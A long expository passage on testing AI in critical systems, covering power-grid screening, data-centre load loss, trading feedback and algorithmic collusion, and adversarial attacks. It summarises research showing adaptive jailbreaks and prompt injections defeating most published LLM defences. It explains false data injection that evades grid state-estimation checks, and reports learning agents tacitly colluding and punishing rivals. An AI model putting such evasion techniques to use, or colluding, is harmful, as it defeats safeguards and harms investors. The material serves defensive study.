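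Recall is hard to measure because dangerous pairs are rare. A random test set of 100,000 pairs would contain 0.8 of them on average and have a 45% chance of containing none. By the zero-failure bound, a model has to catch about 300 dangerous pairs without missing one to support a claim of 99% recall. This grid has only 100 at any one time, so engineers would have to collect examples from many hours, and neighbouring hours may contain much the same cases.

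Developers can create dangerous cases by simulating a grid under stress. The model then learns which conditions are dangerous in the simulation. If the simulator keeps customers connected during a fault, the model will not learn about cascades in which they disconnect. Testing it on more cases from the same simulator would not expose the mistake.

Neural networks can still make screening much faster. Donnot and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Power System Security Analysis with Guided Dropout*, trained one on single line outages and found that it could predict power flows after double outages without retraining. But a model could have a low average error across all pairs and still make large errors on the few that start cascades, which are the pairs operators need it for. Adding a third outage raises the number of combinations to about 20.8 billion, and in Ohio three major lines had tripped before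 the fast part of the cascade began.

Forecasts have a similar problem, because one that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong on a single night. On December 23, 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought a sudden freeze to the area served by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. Demand came in roughly 9,000 MW above a forecast of about 127,000 MW. The cold that upset the forecast also caused many power stations to fail, which left less supply to cover the error. PJM still avoided cutting off customers.

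Researchers have also trained agents to control simulated grids. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot et al., 2021) reviews competitions for these agents run by RTE, the French transmission operator. In one part of the 2020 contest, a program disconnected lines while the agents tried to keep the grid running. The winning agent, from Baidu, did much better than taking no action but still failed to keep the grid running in some of the test scenarios. Today's agents may be considerably better, but an average score would still be a poor basis for putting one in charge of a real grid, since a single failed scenario could represent a regional blackout.

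### Data centres that disconnect together

Data centres, including those that train and run AI, have become a source of sudden, shared disturbances. Losing a large amount of demand can upset a grid's balance as badly as losing a power station, but it makes frequency and voltage rise instead of fall.

On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centre demand disappeared from the grid in northern Virginia within minutes. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to a failed lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges. The control system tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which is standard practice because many faults clear by themselves. This one did not, and the attempts produced six faults in 82 seconds. The grid's protection systems cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, but each fault caused a sharp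 dip in voltage.

Some of the data centres had controls that counted these dips. After three within a minute, a typical control switched the site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

The grid's frequency rose only slightly, from 60 to 60.047 Hz, operators brought the voltage back to normal, and no blackout followed. But the customers' own controls, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected all of this demand, and grid operators had not expected it.

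A similar amount of demand disconnected from the grid on February 17, 2025, and the largest event so far came on July 22, 2026. PJM reported that after a mechanical failure took a line out of service in northern Virginia, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. In the branching model's terms, each megawatt in the first wave led to about 0.37 MW in the second. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, and operators needed nine minutes to bring the balance of supply and demand back within limits.

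In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that an event like this looks like a success from inside a data centre, because the backup system works and the computers keep running. Savalia blames the practice of copying one design across sites, which makes many sites respond to a voltage dip in the same way. A test of one site's backup system would count this response as a pass, even though it causes trouble when dozens of sites respond together.

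The cause was electrical protection, not the AI software, and the published accounts do not separate AI from other computing. But AI is making the problem larger by increasing the number and size of data centres. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30,000 MW by 2030 (PJM, 2026). If the total reached 40,000 MW and the same share disconnected as in July 2026, the grid would lose about 15,000 MW of demand.

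NERC (2026) told its board that planners had missed the risk because their studies did not predict these losses. A grid could therefore meet the N-1 criterion in planning studies even though a single line fault could remove more demand than planners had allowed for. NERC also surveyed grid companies and found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for assessing computing sites.

In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks planners to collect each site's backup-power and protection settings and to work out which faults could make many sites disconnect together. It also calls for recorders that capture how sites behave during faults, and for tests at 10% above and below normal voltage with the computers running. Companies had to respond to the alert but did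 not have to take the recommended actions. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that in November NERC and PJM sent the federal energy regulator proposals for binding requirements.

Testing each site once would not be enough, because its behaviour can change without new construction, such as when a technician alters the backup settings or an owner converts a cryptocurrency mine to AI training. NERC therefore wants such changes to trigger a new study of the surrounding grid.

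## Finance: models that amplify each other's trades or learn to collude

When the voltage dipped in northern Virginia, dozens of data centres reacted the same way because their controls followed the same design. Traders in a financial market also react to a shared signal, the price, and each reaction changes the price for everyone else. A model that sells when prices fall can push them down further and cause other models to sell. Models that learn from experience can also learn to stop competing, even if nobody instructs them to.

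### How selling feeds on itself

Many funds sell when prices fall because they trade with borrowed money. Suppose a fund holds £1 billion of shares, bought with £200 million of its own money and £800 million of loans, and its model keeps the holding at five times the fund's own money. If prices fall 1%, the fund loses £10 million, leaving it with shares worth £990 million and £190 million of its own money. Five times £190 million is £950 million, so the model sells £40 million of shares.

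Those sales lower the price. If it takes £2 billion of selling to lower the price by 1%, then £40 million lowers it by 0.02%. Let g, the gain, be the further fall caused by each 1% fall, so that g is 0.02 here. The further fall causes more selling, and a 1% shock grows to a total of

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

per cent, the same sum as in the branching model of power outages. With one fund the total is 1.02%, which its manager would hardly notice.

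If 40 funds of this size use the same model, each 1% fall triggers £1.6 billion of sales. This raises g to 0.8, so a 1% shock becomes a 5% fall.

| Funds using the model | Gain g | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.02% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.67% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 45 | 0.9 | 10% |

At 50 funds, g reaches 1 and the sum has no limit. A real fall would stop somewhere, because cheap shares attract buyers or the exchange halts trading. But the example is optimistic in assuming that the market can always absorb the same amount of selling. Market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, provide much of that capacity, and they often pull back when prices move fast. If it took only £1 billion of selling to lower the price by 1%, each fund's gain would double, and 25 funds would bring g to 1.

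A fund usually tests a trading model by running it on past prices, which is called backtesting. Those prices don't respond to the model's trades, so the test leaves out the effect of the fund's own £40 million sale. An engineer can add an estimate of that effect, but it is only 0.02 percentage points. Nearly all of the missing 4 points come from the other 39 funds, whose holdings and models are secret. If those funds adopted the model recently, past prices won't reflect their use of it either. Each of the 40 funds could therefore run its test correctly, get a reassuring result and still be caught in the 5% fall.

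### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Something like this seems to have happened in the week of August 6, 2007, to hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models. These funds bought shares they expected to do well and bet against others, so that their gains and losses from moves in the whole market would roughly cancel out. Many of them suffered unprecedented losses that week, although the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose slightly.

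Hedge funds do not publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed events indirectly by simulating a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently lagged and betting against those that had recently done well. The strategy lost about 6.9% in the three days from August 7, then gained 5.9% on August 10. A fund following it with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of its own money would have lost about a quarter of its capital in those three days. If the fund had then sold to limit its losses, it would have missed the gain on August 10.

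Khandani and Lo suggested that one or more large portfolios had been sold very fast, probably by a fund or trading desk that needed cash or wanted to cut risk. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar positions, and some of them then had to sell too. The quick rebound supports this account, because prices that fall on bad news about companies don't usually recover within days.

In a follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to estimate when the selling occurred. Their simulations suggest a small sell-off on August 1 that lasted 45 minutes, and a larger one on August 6 that lasted from the opening until 1 p.m. They also gave more weight to other conditions, namely that funds had been reducing their borrowing throughout July and that some market makers withdrew starting on August 8.

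Both studies present their explanations as conjectures, and neither identifies the seller. In the feedback example, more funds sell together when their portfolios are similar, and each sale has a larger effect when market makers withdraw. Both conditions raise g, so the size of the losses alone cannot show which mattered more.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

During the Flash Crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 600 points in five minutes and recovered most of that within the next 20 minutes.

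The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly concluded that a large investor triggered the crash by selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which track the S&P 500 and were worth over $4 billion. The investor used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The algorithm sold the contracts in about 20 minutes.

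Trading volume is a poor measure of how much buyers want, so a limit of 9% of volume was less cautious than it sounds. High-frequency traders, whose computers hold positions for seconds at a time, bought some of the contracts and then passed them among themselves. The regulators found that in one 14-second stretch these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute (1/0.09), its sales would keep accelerating without any new interest from buyers.

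Many participants then withdrew, leaving too little liquidity for others to trade at reasonable prices. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, which outlines the official report, notes that some securities traded at "absurd" prices. A few shares sold for a cent. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

The cause remains disputed. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report, that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and buyers were already scarce when the big sale began. CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected that the investor had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders made the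 crash worse but did not start it.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao, who had placed large sell orders on the day of the crash that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders to mislead other traders. The authorities said he had contributed to the crash, but several researchers doubted that his orders could have caused it. The dispute is mostly about what triggered the fall, whereas its speed and depth depended on how other traders and their programs reacted. A similar sale in a calmer market might have had little effect.

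### Herding among language-model traders

The trading programs of 2007 and 2010 followed relatively simple rules. Agents built on large language models can read the news and weigh arguments, so researchers have asked whether these agents would copy one another as people do.

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by giving language models a trading game from earlier experiments with people. In a typical version, an asset is equally likely to be worth £0 or £100. Each trader privately receives a hint about its value that is right 70% of the time, then buys, sells or does nothing. The price starts at £50. If the first trader buys, everyone can infer that the trader's hint pointed to £100, and the price rises to £70.

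If the second trader's hint is bad, the two hints cancel out, so the asset is worth £50 on average and the trader should sell at £70. A good hint would make it worth about £84, and the trader should buy. The trader should therefore follow their own hint in both cases, and a trader who ignores a bad hint and buys because others have bought is herding. The language models herded less than people had. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, they relied mostly on their own information. Hansen and Lee could still get them to herd by telling them to maximise profit in a version of the game where following the crowd is profitable.

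*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a different game, in which people often produce bubbles and crashes even though they know what the asset is worth. Some markets contained copies of a single model, and others contained several competing models. The models generally kept the price near the asset's true value and showed only a slight tendency towards bubbles. Their strategies varied less than human traders' strategies.

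This last finding makes the result less reassuring. Traders with similar strategies will keep a market calm while they are right about what an asset is worth. The true value was known in this game, but real investors have to estimate it. If the models share an error in that estimate, there may be few traders with a different view to correct it.

The hints in the Federal Reserve game also came to each trader separately. If 40 traders receive independent hints that are each right 70% of the time, most of the hints will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If 40 funds use one model to read the same news, they may in effect share a single hint, and then all 40 would be wrong together 30% of the time. A test for copying would not detect this, because no fund has copied another.

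Other simulations have produced less stable markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes TwinMarket, in which optimistic beliefs spread among up to 1,000 simulated investors and fed a bubble. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* found that similar prompts led agents to trade in similar ways. Agents in such markets may also keep following their instructions at a loss, so a shared prompt can matter as much as a shared model. Fin-Bias found that models copy analysts' ratings when these appear in their input. Agents can therefore ignore each other and still all follow the same analyst.

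These results conflict less than they seem to, because they test different situations. The Federal Reserve game tests whether an agent with its own information ignores it and follows the crowd, while the simulations with shared prompts or ratings test what happens when agents have little information of their own. Agents in live markets may often have little information of their own, since most funds read much the same news.

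The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure is an existing way to measure herding in real trading. It compares the share of active funds buying a particular stock with the usual share of buyers, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. If half of trades are normally purchases and 70% of active funds buy one stock, the gap is 20 percentage points before the correction for chance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied this or similar measures to live trading by AI agents.

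### How algorithms can collude without an agreement

In ordinary collusion, competitors agree to keep prices high. Learning algorithms can reach the same result by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* with two simulated firms that sold similar products and repeatedly set prices.

Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps a table of scores, Q(s, a), which estimate the long-run profit from choosing price a in situation s. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updated the score for the price it had just used:

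Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

π is the profit from that round, and the last term is the best score available in the new situation s′. The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, set at 0.95, determines how much future profit counts. At first the programs often tried prices at random. They did so less and less over time, until they always chose the price with the best score. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

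With production costs of 1 per unit, competing firms would charge about 1.47 and a cartel about 1.92. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the cartel's, the programs typically earned between 70% and 90%. The programs earned 85% in the case that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices could simply mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price and watched the other. The second program cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the old level. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep prices high.

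Traders can collude by holding back orders instead of raising prices. Suppose two traders learn that a share is worth £1.20 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10p. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by 80p and each makes £1,600. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by 60p and each makes £1,800.

One trader could earn still more, £2,025, by secretly buying 4,500 shares while the other held back. But if the other then returned to competing, both would make £200 less in every later round, which would cancel the one-off gain of £225 within two rounds. Other investors lose from the collusion because the price reflects only half of the good news instead of two-thirds.

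In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators who knew something about an asset's value and used Q-learning to choose their orders. Other investors traded for unrelated reasons, and a market maker set the price. The speculators learned to react too weakly to their information and made more profit than competition would allow. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that this made prices less informative and the market less liquid, and that it happened without any agreement, communication or intent.

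The speculators colluded in two ways. In some markets they learned to threaten punishment if a rival stopped cooperating, as the pricing programs had. This worked only under limited conditions, because a trader sees the price but not a rival's orders. If unrelated trading moves the price a lot, nobody can tell whether a rival has stopped cooperating. In other markets the speculators held back because they shared a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

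The example with two traders shows how that flaw can work. Suppose unrelated trading randomly raises or lowers the price by 50p. When the price moves against the traders, one who buys 4,500 shares loses £225, whereas one who buys 3,000 still makes £300. A program that has this loss early may give the larger order a low score and stop trying it, so it never learns that the larger order earns more on average. If every trader's program makes this mistake, they all place smaller orders and make more money. This kind of collusion needs no threats, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that it can persist even in efficient markets.

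Market makers may also drift into collusion. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a simulation by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers using deep reinforcement learning settled on wider gaps between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. Wider gaps make trading more expensive for investors.

### Training time and realism

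Many economists doubted that pricing programs could learn to collude in practice, because the learning took so long. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average in the case examined closely. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern learning method in a similar market and found that collusion could emerge within 50,000 rounds.

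| How often firms change prices | 850,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 2,300 years | 137 years |
| Once an hour | 97 years | 5.7 years |
| Once a minute | 590 days | 35 days |

The objection is therefore strong for a shop that changes prices daily, but much weaker for fast markets. A trading program that acted once a second through a six-and-a-half-hour trading day would complete 850,000 rounds in about seven weeks, although it would probably need more rounds than a pricing program because market prices are so noisy. Firms can also train their programs in simulation before using them, but a program that learned to collude with a simulated rival might not keep colluding with a real one that had learned differently.

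Frick also found that learned punishments made undercutting unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. In the rest, a firm could still gain by lowering its price for a round, so any high prices were less secure. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs reached much more competitive prices when they worked out what other prices would have earned, instead of learning only from the price they had charged. Better algorithms might therefore remove collusion that comes from poor learning, but they could also get better at collusion that relies on punishment.

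The simulated markets are also very simple. Frick's had two identical firms, predictable demand and constant costs. Real markets have more competitors, and a new trader can enter and take the profit that others give up by holding back. The fall from 85% to 56% as the number of firms rose from two to four suggests that markets with more competitors are safer, unless many of them use the same program.

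The best-known field evidence on algorithmic collusion comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. They inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices, so the result is suggestive, and petrol retailing is very different from stock trading. Nobody has shown that AI traders have learned to collude in a live financial market.

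If trading programs had learned to collude, it would be hard to notice. A firm that tests its program alone will see it trade cautiously and make money, with no suspicious messages or forbidden orders. The collusion is in how the programs respond to one another, and a backtest on fixed prices removes those responses.

### Could AI make markets steadier?

In the feedback example, every fund sells as prices fall. If 10 other funds of similar influence had models that bought when prices fell, each would reduce the gain, g, by 0.02. This would lower g from 0.8 to 0.6, and a 1% shock would cause a 2.5% fall instead of 5%. AI could therefore steady markets if it helped more investors recognise when a price had fallen too far. The calm trading that Henning and colleagues observed gives some support for this.

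The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) adds that better use of data could improve risk management, so fewer heavily indebted funds would be forced to sell. It also cites the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, as saying that AI could let investment managers tailor portfolios more closely to individual clients. Investors with different holdings are less likely to sell the same assets at the same time.

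In October 2024, Abbas, Cohen and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote in *AI-driven trading could lead to faster and more efficient markets* that AI could improve risk management and make trading easier, but also increase volatility in times of stress. A market can be calmer on most days and still fall further on the worst ones. Years of quiet trading would then provide little evidence about the danger, and they might encourage funds to borrow more, which raises g.

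### Official views of the risk

The most detailed assessments come from the Bank of England, which in 2025 described how funds that rely on a few common models or data sources could take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. The Bank reported that herding and market concentration ranked highest when IMF staff asked market participants about the risks of generative AI. The Bank also considered that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, or collude without their managers' knowledge.

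The Bank has consistently judged that this has not happened yet. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading or investment. An important reason was that firms considered the systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. The committee expected the risks to grow and thought adoption could speed up sharply once the technology improved.

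That restraint may not last, because a fund bears its own losses but not the losses its selling causes elsewhere. The committee made this point about AI agents in payments and markets. In the 40-fund example, a manager who chose a more cautious model would give up some profit but reduce the total fall only from 5% to about 4.5%.

By autumn, firms had delegated somewhat more. In the Bank's October 2026 survey, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set limits, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of work, not just trading. In November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but warned that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond. This could happen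 even if every agent worked as intended. Earlier that month, Hall had warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

The FSB's view is similar. In November 2024 it warned that common models and data sources could increase correlations in trading, lending and pricing, Investment Executive reported. Its October 2025 guidance lists market correlations among the things supervisors should track, according to A-Team Insight. Andrew Bailey is both the Bank's governor and the FSB's chair, so the two bodies' agreement is weaker evidence than it might appear. In an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers, he raised the issues of growing debt in financial markets and the risks of the most advanced AI models together, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks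 arising from frontier AI models* (2026). In the feedback example, more borrowing raises g even if no fund changes its model.

Officials currently worry more about other dangers from AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called cyberattacks her most immediate concern in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also emphasises cyber threats, dependence on a few suppliers and the high share prices of AI companies. For trading, Breeden suggested studying whether markets need a "kill switch" to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

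Evidence from real trading is still inconclusive, so central banks have begun running their own experiments. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents built on language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare them with agents that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to identify what causes correlated behaviour, measure how much it amplifies a shock and test ways to reduce it. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee in April, Breeden (2026) said such work could also explore whether trading agents' objectives should reflect public policy goals as well as profit.

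## Attackers who choose the input

An attacker changes a model's input on purpose to make the model fail, whereas funds that sell together rarely mean to change the prices that one another's models receive. A reliability test estimates how often a model fails on its usual inputs, but an attacker needs only one input that makes it fail and a way to deliver it.

### Average case and worst case

A reliability test estimates the failure probability p, the average of f(x) over the operational profile, where f(x) is 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds. An attacker is interested in the worst case,

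w = max f(x), over every input x that the attacker can produce.

If even one of those inputs causes a failure, w is 1, however rarely that input occurs in normal use. A tiny p is therefore almost no evidence about w.

Suppose one input in a billion makes a model fail. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including a failure (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000). The engineer will almost certainly see no failures, and can correctly claim that the model fails on fewer than 3 in a million ordinary inputs.

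A directed search can be much faster than random guessing. For example, a fraud model might use 30 yes-or-no features of a payment, with only one of the roughly one billion combinations (2³⁰) letting a fraudulent payment through. A thief guessing at random would typically need hundreds of millions of tries. But if the model also returns a suspicion score that falls with each correct feature, the thief can change one feature at a time and succeed within 31 tries. Real systems seldom give such clear hints, but even vague hints shorten the search.

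The thief can then reuse the pattern. If 1 payment in 10,000 follows it, the model fails at about that rate, which is 100,000 times the rate in the test.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. A model might read a slightly altered picture of a 7 as a different digit.

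Small changes to an input can be enough to change a model's answer if an attacker chooses them. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and changes its answer if the total moves by 0.5. Random noise that shifts every pixel by 0.01 mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by only 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each pixel by the same amount in whichever direction helps, which moves the total by 1. An engineer who tested this model on noisy pictures would almost never see the answer change.

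Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, tested many attacks and defences on ResNet, a widely used type of image-recognition network. No version came close to the failure rates that safety standards allow, and every defence made the network less accurate on ordinary pictures. They treat the failure rate under attack as an upper limit on failures in bad but natural conditions, because dust or lens flare could alter a picture in similar ways. That limit is probably very loose, since natural noise rarely lines up with a model's weights, so the rate is more useful as a measure of what an attacker could do.

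An attacker doesn't always need to see inside the model. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an input built to fool one model also fools others trained for the same task. The attacker can train a substitute on the real model's answers and search it for weaknesses without the owner noticing. An attacker may need few answers to copy a very simple model. If the model has 50 inputs and 51 unknown parameters and reports its confidence each time, 51 answers may be enough to work out all the parameters, because each answer supplies one equation. Transfer, like shared errors, also makes it less useful to buy models from different vendors, because they can fail on the same input.

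However, attacks do not always transfer well, so a defender who tests only with transferred attacks can become overconfident. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a learned detector that scored 0.96 on clean data, where 1 is perfect. Attacks transferred from a substitute model lowered the score to 0.80, about the same as a random search did. An attacker who could query the detector itself lowered it to 0.67.

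Meyers (2025) writes in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that such attacks often take little computation, which favours the attacker. Meyers also found that common robustness measures poorly predict how a model performs under real attacks.

### Defences that pass fixed tests

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. Like testing on last year's fraud, this is weak because a real attacker can study the defence and look for an attack that isn't in the collection.

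Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for large language models against attacks adapted to each defence. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

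The adaptive attacks repeatedly proposed an input, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. They worked against every type of defence in the study:

- Two defences added instructions or markers to help the model concentrate on its real task. On a fixed set of attacks the success rate was as low as 1%, but it rose above 95% when the attacks adapted.
- One defence trained the model on examples of earlier attacks. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate, and the adaptive attack reached 96%.
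- Four defences used a separate model to filter out suspicious inputs. The attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
- One defence relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every case. Only one of the hundreds of people had to succeed for a case to count, so this doesn't mean that a typical person could match that result.

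The attackers in the study had plenty of computing power, and in some tests they could see the filter's confidence score. A defence that forces an attacker to spend days on a search might be enough to protect a small payment, because the search would cost the thief more than the payment is worth. Nasr and colleagues do not count this as real security, and for a power grid they are probably right, since a hostile government could easily afford a few days of computing. They still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters block careless attackers cheaply.

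These results apply most directly to assistants that read manuals and advisories an attacker could alter, like the one in the hypothetical grid case. They are less informative about a load forecaster that reads only numbers, although misleading numbers can cause a model to make errors too.

### False data in grid state estimation

Grid operators cannot measure everything on a grid directly, so they use a calculation called state estimation to work out the condition of the whole grid from thousands of meter readings. They then use the result to check whether the grid could survive the loss of a line.

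Meters sometimes break, so the software checks whether the readings fit together. Suppose meters at a substation correctly report 100 MW arriving on one line, and 60 MW and 40 MW leaving on two others. If the second meter wrongly reports 70 MW, the figures don't add up and the software raises an alarm. But if the three meters report 110, 70 and 40 MW, the figures add up, and the software accepts them even though the first two are false.

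Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, a fuller version of a paper from 2009, showed that this weakness is general. In a simplified model of a grid, the readings z depend on the grid's state x through

z = Hx + e,

where the matrix H describes the grid and e is measurement error. The software finds the best estimate x̂ and calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain. A large residual causes an alarm.

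Now suppose that the false data equal Hc, exactly the change in readings that a real change c in the grid would have produced. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The false data leaves the residual unchanged, so the check cannot detect it. Engineers designed the check for broken meters, whose errors rarely fit the grid's equations.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that this attack would be hard in practice. The attacker needs to know the grid's current layout, which power companies guard closely and which often changes because of maintenance and breakdowns. The attacker also has to alter readings from meters that are often inside protected substations. The simplified equations become inaccurate for large grids, and an experienced operator may notice something wrong. In the best-known cyberattacks on a power grid, in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016,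 the attackers opened circuit breakers remotely rather than using this method.

Later work has confirmed some of these limits and weakened others. Hoque and colleagues simulated a small grid using the full equations and found that false data designed with the simplified equations escaped the check only if the attacker knew between half and all of the layout. In a related test, attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to catch because they made large changes that were inconsistent with each other. An attacker with complete knowledge shifted one estimated voltage angle by 4 degrees without setting off any alarm.

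*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) argues that the blind spot is inherent in checking consistency and exists even when the attacker doesn't know the particular grid in detail. Secrecy about the layout therefore protects less than Liu and colleagues had hoped, though the attacker would still have to tamper with the readings.

### How learned detectors fare

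A learned detector might notice patterns that the standard check ignores. Xiao and Weng's argument also applies to learned detectors that only check whether readings are consistent with each other, so a useful detector has to use information beyond that consistency.

Hoque and colleagues tested a detector that combined electrical measurements with data about network traffic. Its score, which takes account of both missed attacks and false alarms, depended heavily on the test:

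| How they tested the detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean data in shuffled order | 0.96 |
| Clean data, trained on earlier periods and tested on later ones | 0.88 |
| Clean data, tested only on the last quarter of each recording | 0.80 |
| Adaptive attacker altering electrical measurements | 0.67 |
| Adaptive attacker altering network data too | 0.34 |

Shuffling inflated the score because readings taken half a second apart are nearly identical, so a shuffled test contains near-copies of the training data. Four other types of model also scored lower on later data, and the choice of test affected the score more than the choice among the better models. Even the lower scores on clean data may be too high, because each type of attack came from its own recording session and the detector could have learned to recognise the session rather than the attack.

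The two attack scores have the opposite problem, because the attacker could edit the detector's inputs directly without having to obey the laws of physics. When Hoque and colleagues repeated the experiment on a simulated grid and required all the false readings to fit the grid's equations, the score still fell from 0.97 to 0.33. In a harder version of that test, the detector caught only 26% of attacks, and training it on similar attacks raised this to 53%.

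The data a detector receives may matter more than the quality of its model. On real control-system traffic, a detector that read only message headers caught 87% to 98% of attacks that disrupted the flow of messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values inside. A better model would not help much with the second kind of attack, because the headers do not contain those values.

Hoque and colleagues tested a more promising approach, which also compares the estimated state of the grid with its normal operating patterns. In a small simulated grid, it caught every gradual attack they tried. In a larger one, it caught 48% of the slowest attacks, compared with 14% for a method that looks for sudden changes.

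*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) uses a changing pool of models so that an attacker can't prepare for a particular one. In simulation, the pool detected up to 94.2% of attacks designed to fool learned detectors, and more than 99% when the operator also changed the grid itself. If each attempt had an independent 94.2% chance of detection, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting one through in 12 attempts. The failed attempts would probably alert the operator first, but the detection rate doesn't account for that.

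### Poisoned training data

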